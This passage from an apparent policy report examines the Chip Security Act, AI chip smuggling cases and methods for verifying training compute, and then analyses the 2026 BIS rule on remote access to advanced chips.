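Under the June text, Commerce must report to Congress on the available methods within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, these deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. Commerce would begin a series of reviews of stronger methods by the end of 2028 and have up to two years after a review to require them.

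The text also permits Commerce to keep a record of covered chips with the location and "current end-user" of each. This would be close to a registry, but Commerce doesn't have to create it. The requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States, so the law would not help an auditor of a training run in Texas. Commerce could not use the law to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Ruling out physical changes makes it easier to cover existing chips, but auditors would have to rely on the security features manufacturers have already built in.

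In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That average of $2 million a year would fund rules and some oversight, but hardly a large corps of inspectors. Chipmakers and their customers would therefore probably do most of the counting, and Commerce would check their reports.

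The bill is close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the version the House had passed had no comparable provisions (Markus Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the negotiators needed agreed to include the bill in the final package. Maggie Eastland reported this for Bloomberg the next day, adding that the Chip Security Act and two related bills had changed little. At that point the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the details of the June version could still change.

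### Is location tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who sponsored the bill with Huizenga, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

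Foster's account is one politician's memory of private conversations about his own bill and would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits with what others have reported. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November also makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

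The industry has a stronger argument when it says that nobody has tested tracking against people who want to defeat it. Google has no motive to deceive itself about where its chips are. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that location technology can be brittle and is untested at scale, and that users can easily fool methods that rely on the device's own report or on the layout of the network. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes the 2025 draft for not explaining how to verify a chip's location once somebody has compromised its secure hardware.

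The Action Fund replies that the trade associations' condition is impossible to meet, because they want the technology proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it at that scale. This is a fair reply, but it is a better argument for introducing the technology gradually and publishing failure rates than for confidence in the results.

The objection applies mainly to location signals, which are only one of the bill's options. Inspectors have long counted companies' equipment and could count servers too, but they would find it harder to do so often enough in many countries. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September that location signals were the cheapest option. If that is right, they are the only option that Commerce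 could easily afford to use everywhere, although they are untested.

Another objection is that the bill could weaken trust in American products abroad. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that one version raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could make foreign customers fear that the US government would learn what they run on their chips. Huizenga's June text does not mention workloads. It would keep location checks separate from inspections of what the chips compute, much as separate auditors would.

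### Tracking methods and the smuggling cases

Several American prosecutions show what a tracking system would face. In November 2025, prosecutors indicted three people for allegedly smuggling advanced chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026, they charged three more people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, in a much larger case. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the co-founder's indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency.

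Prosecutors allege that people associated with Super Micro helped divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports allegations that the participants falsified paperwork and put out dummy server shells, and that the real machines went on to China after the inspections. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Nvidia denied any knowledge of the scheme and said it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

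If the allegations are true, the scheme got past both a paper record and a physical inspection. The four methods would have dealt with it differently:

| Method | Dummy shells at the declared site | Real servers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Registry built from company reports | Lists the chips as present | Has no entry |
| Count of machines by eye | Passes | No inspector visits |
| Signed answer to an inspector connected to the machine | Fails, because a shell has no chip | No inspector visits |
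| Signed and timed answer over the network | No answer | Too slow, or no answer if offline |

A careful smuggler could hide a small computer in each shell to forward the inspector's challenge to the real chip in China. The signature would then be valid, but the detour would add at least 20 ms to an answer from Singapore. Even an inspector standing in front of the machine would therefore need to time the answer or look inside the case.

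None of the methods would locate servers in China that never connect to an outside network. They would only show that chips were missing from where they should be. To find the chips, investigators would need other evidence, such as information from people inside the smuggling operations. A bill that has passed the Senate would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

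Nobody knows how many chips are missing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as two senators later quoted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. That same month, AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) put the number of smuggled chips at tens of thousands a year. By October 2026, Nvidia was saying that governments and the press had found an insignificant amount of diversion, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has.

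Trade records do little to settle how many chips are diverted. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified Nvidia chips worth only $13.4 million moving along regional smuggling routes. That is about 0.5 per cent of what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case alone. Either the allegation is greatly exaggerated or, more probably, most diverted chips leave no recognisable trace in customs data.

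### Who counted Megaspeed's chips?

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips; C4ADS linked it to purchases of $4.6 billion. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. Huang has defended Nvidia's dealings with the company. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said in 2026.

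Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed this in her opening statement at a Senate hearing on 3 December. She said Huang must have counted with his eyes closed, because the chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in data centres, including a project in Shanghai (Justin Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). She was relying on press reports, and no court has ruled on the matter.

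Huang and Warren could both be right about the facts. Nvidia might have found every chip in place when it checked, and some might have gone to Shanghai the following month. Huang gave no date for the check. In April 2026, after Megaspeed had bought the chips, its landlord at a Malaysian data centre ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s need 25 megawatts, so that capacity could power about 55,000. Any chips Megaspeed had there would have had to move, and an earlier count at that building would no longer show where they were.

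Nvidia may also have made one of the mistakes described above. If its team visited by appointment, it could have counted borrowed machines, and if it counted cases, it could have included empty ones. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Nvidia was checking its own customer and Huang's statement contains nothing they can test. To resolve the dispute, investigators would need the serial numbers of all the chips Megaspeed bought, a record of when and where Nvidia saw each one, and a new unannounced count by someone other than Nvidia, with signed and timed responses from the chips that are still running.

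## Can an outsider verify what a training cluster was used for?

An outside auditor can check a developer's account of a cluster by estimating how much work the cluster did, comparing the total with what the developer declares, and looking for evidence that explains any difference. The auditor can't yet prove what every chip computed. Shavit's weight snapshots would come closest to such proof, but no chip records them yet.

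### Compute accounting

There are two ways to estimate the compute of a training run. One is the hardware calculation used earlier for 20,000 H100s: chips × peak speed × utilisation (the share of that speed achieved) × time. The other starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. For every token, each weight accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that weight.

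Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that run. This matches the total Meta reported for its cluster of 16,384 H100s, as cited in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would need 67 days for this.

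If the operator's records instead show the chips working at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, the hardware estimate is 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the declared model accounts for only two-thirds of it. The remaining 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP is nearly twice the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (10^25 FLOP). There may be an innocent explanation, such as small experiments, tests of the finished model, or work repeated after a hardware fault. The auditor would ask for records of each and subtract that compute, and anything left would be undeclared.

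Utilisation is the hardest term to check. If the developer claims the chips averaged only 27 per cent utilisation over the 100 days, the gap disappears. Each percentage point equals 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the auditor needs an independent estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than the work requires, and physical measurements that don't fit the declared job. Predicting what an honestly declared job should look like is still an open research problem.

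The model formula can also give the wrong figure for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses roughly 32 billion per token. An auditor who entered the full trillion would overstate the declared compute about thirtyfold, and the excess could easily hide another large run.

### Operator records and power meters

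Cloud operators already collect much of the data an auditor would need, because they use it to bill customers and find faults. Ansari lists the type of chips, the hours they ran, how they were connected, their power draw and their network traffic. An auditor can use these records immediately and at little extra cost. But one operator's records don't cover a customer's work elsewhere, and a developer that owns its cluster has no separate operator to keep such records.

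An auditor can partly check the records against electricity use. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, and at that rate Meta's cluster would draw about 20 megawatts. If the meter showed nearly that much on days when the developer said the chips were idle, the auditor would have good reason to ask questions. But climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead an auditor to mistake other work for training.

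Sensors near the chips would give more detail than a meter for the whole building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that narrow margins of error might require one sensor per chip, or millions of devices worldwide. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. An error of 5 per cent on a cluster of 100,000 H100s is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Power data are therefore good for finding large discrepancies, but could miss a serious training run that uses a small percentage of a very large cluster.

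### Classifying workloads

Training and inference (running a finished model) put different loads on a cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that chips constantly exchange updates to the model during training but communicate sparsely during inference. A classifier is a program that learns such patterns from labelled examples. It can use telemetry, the routine measurements that machines send to their operator, such as power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic.

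Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But when training jobs are rare, most alarms can be false. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. An auditor could use the alarms to decide which records to request, but a single alarm would be weak evidence against a developer.

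Classification takes little extra work because operators already have the telemetry, and it reveals neither code nor data. Ansari considers it ready for use where the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to fool it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists total compute and its split between training and inference among the properties that outsiders can verify now or soon. Those figures may be enough for a rule about how much training a developer may do. They are too coarse for a rule about which model it may train or what data it may use, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats classification as a supplement to other evidence.

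### Chips that sign for the code they run

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip can attest to the program it loads there, so an auditor who knows the hash of an approved program can confirm that the chip ran it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could also report how much compute they used, on what data, and with which other chips. The auditor would not need to see the weights.

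Developers can already use a limited open-source version of such certificates. But a certificate for one job does not account for the chip's other jobs. To rule out undeclared work, the chip would have to certify everything it ran, using firmware the owner could not switch off or replace.

Using the features already in the chips is cheap but risky, because such hardware has a poor security record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related technologies in 2024. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which gives both examples, adds that manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

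One proposed alternative puts a separate security processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor would encrypt the chip's traffic, count its operations and erase its own keys if someone opened the enclosure. Its designers expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to make tampering evident, since even a government laboratory couldn't secretly modify thousands of chips one by one. This argument is convincing for attacks on finished chips, but less so for a backdoor added at the design stage or in the factory, because it would affect every chip in the production run.

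### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The statement might be that a training step followed the declared procedure and used the declared data. The auditor never sees the weights and relies on mathematics instead of trusting the chip's reports.

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes a hash of the model's structure, the dataset and the starting weights before training begins. During the run, the chips fingerprint intermediate results, and devices on the network cables fingerprint the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step and a random set of numbers from it. The developer repeats the step and proves that those numbers follow from the inputs covered by the published hash and match the fingerprints. If 1 per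 cent of the numbers were wrong, a random sample of 4,605 would miss all the wrong ones with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. Each proof can also update a running total of FLOP, so the developer can't exceed a declared limit without failing the check.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times. Most of the saving comes from checking samples and from proof software that handles the chips' own arithmetic efficiently. Producing the proofs would cost an estimated additional fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

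Nobody has demonstrated the complete method. Its largest overhead comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The overhead for a 405-billion-parameter model is only an estimate, and it excludes a common way of splitting a model's layers among chips. With that approach, the existing settings for repeatable results reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

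The earlier systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe have proved much less than their own proposal aims for:

| System | What it proves | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a finished model, in about an hour | 81 million parameters |
| zkLLM | One use of a finished model, in under 15 minutes | 13 billion |
| zkDL | Training of an image-type network | Tens of millions |
| VeriLoRA | One step of limited fine-tuning, in about 250 seconds | 13 billion |
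| The 2026 proposal | A full initial training run | 100 billion to 1 trillion, not yet tested |

VeriLoRA's 13 billion parameters are less impressive than they seem, because this kind of fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also write that nobody has proved backpropagation, the calculation used to work out how a model's weights should change, for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean backpropagation in the chips' real arithmetic, since the earlier systems proved simplified versions.

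They expect a usable prototype in about 36 months if work on thirteen open problems goes well. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so the timetable looks optimistic for frontier models. Even a perfect proof would cover only the run the developer declared, so the auditor would still need compute accounting to find out what the other chips were doing.

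### Checking a cluster without a chip that both sides trust

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes a plan that aims to avoid the need for trustworthy AI chips. It is meant for existing data centres whose owner and auditor are rival states with highly skilled hackers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released the working paper in June, and it also appeared on the forum LessWrong as an invitation to find mistakes.

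A tap on the network cable copies everything that enters or leaves a group of a few hundred AI chips. It hashes the traffic in batches and sends the auditor only the hashes. The owner keeps the traffic and lists what each batch contains, such as a customer's question and the model's answer.

Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed room in the same data centre. If the data are missing or have a different hash, the owner fails the check. Otherwise, at least three small clusters repeat the computation and test whether it broke any rules. The owner, the auditor and a third party each trust one of the clusters. A result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree, and by default it reveals little more than which hashes passed.

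The parts require different kinds of trust:

| Component | Who has to trust it? |
|---|---|
| The owner's AI chips and list of contents | The auditor doesn't, and checks both against the traffic |
| Network taps | The auditor does; the owner repeats the hashing to confirm that nothing else leaves |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both, after inspecting them; they are simple optical parts without software |
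| Small control computers in the sealed room | Each side trusts its own |
| Fast AI chips that repeat the work | Neither; a control computer withholds the answer the owner claimed and compares it afterwards |
| Guards, cameras and random inspections | Both |

Random checks can cover a large cluster with modest resources. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. Another example uses zero-knowledge proofs to check a model with 13 billion parameters on 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. With 100 more chips for the proofs, a day with no violations found would rule out more than 0.028 per cent of requests being forbidden. That share is nearly five million requests a day, so the auditor has to decide how many violations would be dangerous before choosing the sample size.

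Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to be ready to install within weeks or months. Nobody has built the complete system. Engineers do not yet know, for example, whether simple optical taps work reliably on the fastest links.

One LessWrong reader doubted that developers could make every calculation exactly repeatable without rebuilding much of their software. Cankaya, who had tested this for inference, replied that inference is usually repeatable under fixed conditions. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar design that may not need calculations to repeat as exactly. The design measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, because a close match leaves little room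 to send out results from undeclared work.

Another objection was that AI "inspector agents", which would search the sampled data for forbidden uses, might raise so many false alarms that the auditor would start to ignore them. A low false-alarm rate will probably matter as much as secure taps. Cankaya does not settle how the two sides would distinguish a technical fault from cheating.

The design also suits inference better than training. The chips in a training run exchange far more data, so the auditor would have to monitor either the whole cluster as one unit or its much faster internal links. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until methods for training are ready. The taps can't reveal a data centre the auditor doesn't know about, so the system still depends on an accurate chip registry.

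*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines a related scheme, which combines special-purpose monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. It concludes that checks on data centres are possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

### How ready are the options?

Ansari's 20 mechanisms fall into four levels of readiness, and some appear at more than one level because they have an easy and a difficult version. The ones that bear most directly on what a cluster did are:

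| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Operator records, coarse power monitoring, workload classification with a cooperative operator, physical inspection |
| Near-term engineering | Workload classification that resists deception, attestation with existing commercial security features |
| Needs research | On-chip counting of operations, secure hardware that attests to whole training jobs, separate security processors, proof of training |
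| Speculative | Cryptographic locks that require several parties to approve a training run |

The methods that are ready either depend on cooperation or give only coarse results, and the methods that could convince a hostile government still need research. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The review predates the new proposal for zero-knowledge proofs by two months, but that proposal has no working prototype and probably would not have changed the rating.

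Some existing hardware falls between these levels. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and communication, which a cooperative operator could use to reduce uncertainty about utilisation at almost no cost. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware, so their readings are weak evidence if the owner is willing to falsify them.

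### When does inference count as training?

An auditor checking a limit on training compute has to decide which operations count. This used to be fairly easy, because developers did most of the training in one long run on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating the answers is inference, even though its purpose is to train the model.

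This can make a large difference to the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while learning from one takes about six. Suppose a model generates ten tokens for every token that the developer uses to adjust the weights. Generation then takes 20 operations per parameter and learning takes 6, so generation accounts for 77 per cent of the compute. An auditor who applied the usual formula only to the tokens used for learning would find less than a quarter of the total. A classifier could cause a similar undercount by labelling most of the run as ordinary service to customers.

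Ansari warns that classifiers will become less useful if the two kinds of work start to look more alike. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know where the generated answers went, which power readings can't show. Developers could therefore help by reporting three compute totals: one for adjusting weights, one for generating training material, and one for serving users. The regulator could then decide which totals count towards the limit.

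Even a correct total for training compute is becoming less useful for judging what a model can do, because many models perform better when they use more compute on each answer. According to Ansari, researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing this inference compute.

### Training beyond one large cluster

All these methods assume that the auditor knows which chips to examine. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that advances in distributed training could put frontier-scale runs outside rules that cover only large, detectable clusters. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and cluster registration thresholds based on memory as well as computing speed.

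Two of these countermeasures use evidence from outside the data centre. Financial auditors can check whether a company's spending fits the activities it declares. Whistleblowers can report a training run that no meter or tap covers. Many people usually know about a large run: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A reporting programme needs no new hardware, so a regulator could start one quickly. Its success would depend on how many employees knew about a violation and were willing to report it. Fewer employees may know as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

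## Who is responsible when computing power is rented?

When a developer rents chips, several companies hold evidence about the training run, and only the developer can see all of it. American export law long focused on the company that sells the chips. On 19 November 2026, a new rule also made sellers and foreign data-centre operators responsible for who uses the chips after delivery.

### What each company in the chain can see

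Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 H100s to a cloud operator in Malaysia. The operator may put them in a colocation centre, where a third party owns the site and rents out space, equipment or services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. A reseller may then buy computing time in bulk and sell it to a developer, which may be training a model for a client.

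| Company | What it normally sees | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | The buyer, the delivery address, the number and type of chips | Who rents the chips later |
| Owner of the building | Electricity use, visitors, network connections | Whose jobs are running |
| Cloud operator | Customer accounts, chip-hours, telemetry | The reseller's customers, and the code and data |
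| Reseller | The developer's name and payments | What the developer trains, and for whom |
| Developer | The training run, the weights and the client | Who else uses the cluster |

Renting matters to export control because it lets Chinese companies use chips they are not allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, partly for Chinese companies.

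### Earlier plans for customer checks

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued for using cloud providers as intermediaries. They proposed that providers secure their infrastructure, keep records for regulators, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. Their main argument was that providers already hold most of the data these checks need.

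The Commerce Department proposed a narrower scheme in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then.

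The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It instead warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In May 2026 BIS also confirmed that the licence requirement for chips applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Neither step clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting someone else's chips.

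### The remote-access rule

BIS released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule covers computing power supplied to restricted companies, a term used here for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

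A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the chips' total processing performance). In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the licence requirement by choosing not to find out for certain.

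The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked data centers as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, without a dedicated physical connection.

Suppliers must also obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives both companies a commercial reason to keep good records, because a data centre without them may find it hard to buy chips.

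The rule covers more than ownership, since checking ownership alone would miss contractors. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also applies to computing power rented to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. It is unclear from the text Holland & Knight quote whether selling access to a model's answers counts as providing the model, which could matter a great deal to developers with Chinese customers.

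The duties continue after delivery. According to a summary of the rule in National Law Review (2026), an operator that later starts to provide restricted access with chips it already has must obtain authorisation itself. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

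The main exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. Operators who rely on it must file a report with BIS. An auditor would find it hard to confirm that the chips have no other use, since they could run other jobs at night.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who uses them. American-owned recipients are exempt if their suppliers report each month. The reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. National Law Review's list of required contents does not include serial numbers, so the reports would help an auditor check totals in a chip registry but not identify individual chips.

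### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, and the number of chips at the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also be enough. At 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would deliver over 90 days:

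758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The same chips would need about four years to repeat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 run. However, a mixture-of-experts model needs much less compute than a dense model of the same size. In the 90 days, the chips could train a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, as Kimi K2 does, on about 12 trillion tokens, not far below the 15.6 trillion Meta used. The licensing threshold is therefore low for a frontier laboratory but high enough to allow some serious training.

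The threshold limits the speed of the available chips, not the total work they do. A restricted company could rent 757 H100s for a year and get about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP without reaching the threshold. The company might also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated data centres. Training one model across all five could make them "linked", but running separate experiments probably would not, and each operator would see only its own share. BIS can deal with some of these cases individually, because the rule lets it notify a company that particular shipments need a licence.

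An older control may apply even below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. BIS now reads a 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. An operator therefore has to calculate both a customer's total TPP and its share of the site's compute. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s stays under the threshold but uses 60 per cent of the compute. If it rents 1,000 of 10,000, it uses only 10 per cent but exceeds the threshold.

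Power readings would do little to help enforce either test. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 758 H100s draw slightly less than 1 megawatt, and even a precise meter could not show who was renting them. Enforcement therefore depends on customer records.

### Who must know, and who checks the records?

The supplier has to know whom the data centre serves, the data centre has to know who owns its customers and whom those customers serve, and both need records. WilmerHale notes that liability extends to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that took no part in importing it. Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance data centres to review their customers too.

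The responsibility of a reseller that never possesses the chips is less clear, although it may be the only company that can connect the operator's account with the real user. Suppose a Singapore reseller rents 800 H100s from a Malaysian operator on behalf of a local start-up, which is secretly training a model for a Chinese company. The operator checks the start-up's owners and finds no restricted shareholders. The supplier receives records that show no problems and ships more chips. The rule covers this arrangement, but the supplier and operator may not know about it. To discover it, an investigator would need the start-up's contracts and payments, or evidence of where it sent the finished weights.

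The law firms' accounts don't describe any requirement for an independent audit of these files. Neither the supplier nor the operator is independent, since both profit from the business they check. BIS can ask to see what they collected, and they have a reason to be careful because it can punish violations. But BIS has few inspectors, and it would usually see records selected by companies with a financial interest. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could help BIS confirm where the chips are, but not who ultimately rents them.

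An independent auditor could start with the operator's billing records and compare them with its capacity:

available chip-hours = hours billed to customers + operator's own use + idle and repair time

A customer with 758 chips uses about 546,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator leaves that customer off its list, a gap of that size should appear in the accounts, unless the operator has also falsified the idle time. The auditor could then sample customers and trace each one to its owners, the source of its payments and its own clients. This would test the records without exposing any training code, but resellers would also have to show the auditor their records. The rule does not appear to give a private auditor the right to demand that.

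Data centres inside the United States are a larger omission. National Law Review's earlier article concludes that the new control does not cover computing rented from them, because the chips installed there have never left the country. The customer-identification scheme of 2024 would have covered American providers, while the 2026 rule covers foreign sites and does not require anyone to report a particular training run. An auditor of training compute would have needed both measures.

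### Can BIS control the rental of a chip that stays where it is?

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing restrictions on selling chips to the same companies. BIS argues that large-scale computing power could speed up weapons development, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. These risks depend on who uses the chips, not on where they are, so the rule makes sense if the original restrictions do.

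It is unclear whether Congress gave BIS the power to regulate remote access to computing. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations, and Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority.

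BIS can reasonably defend its new control because the licence attaches to the chips. Export regulations treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the goods do not move. BIS says starting to serve a restricted company above the threshold is such a change. The argument is weaker for data centres that were lawfully serving these companies before November. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires them to get a licence within 90 days but does not identify the prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

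BIS's claim about the past has caused the most surprise. The 2023 rule required a licence for exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says these words always included exports on behalf of a company that was the main remote user. It advises companies that violated the rule to disclose this voluntarily. National Law Review's earlier article objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, while BIS says it is only explaining what the rule already meant.

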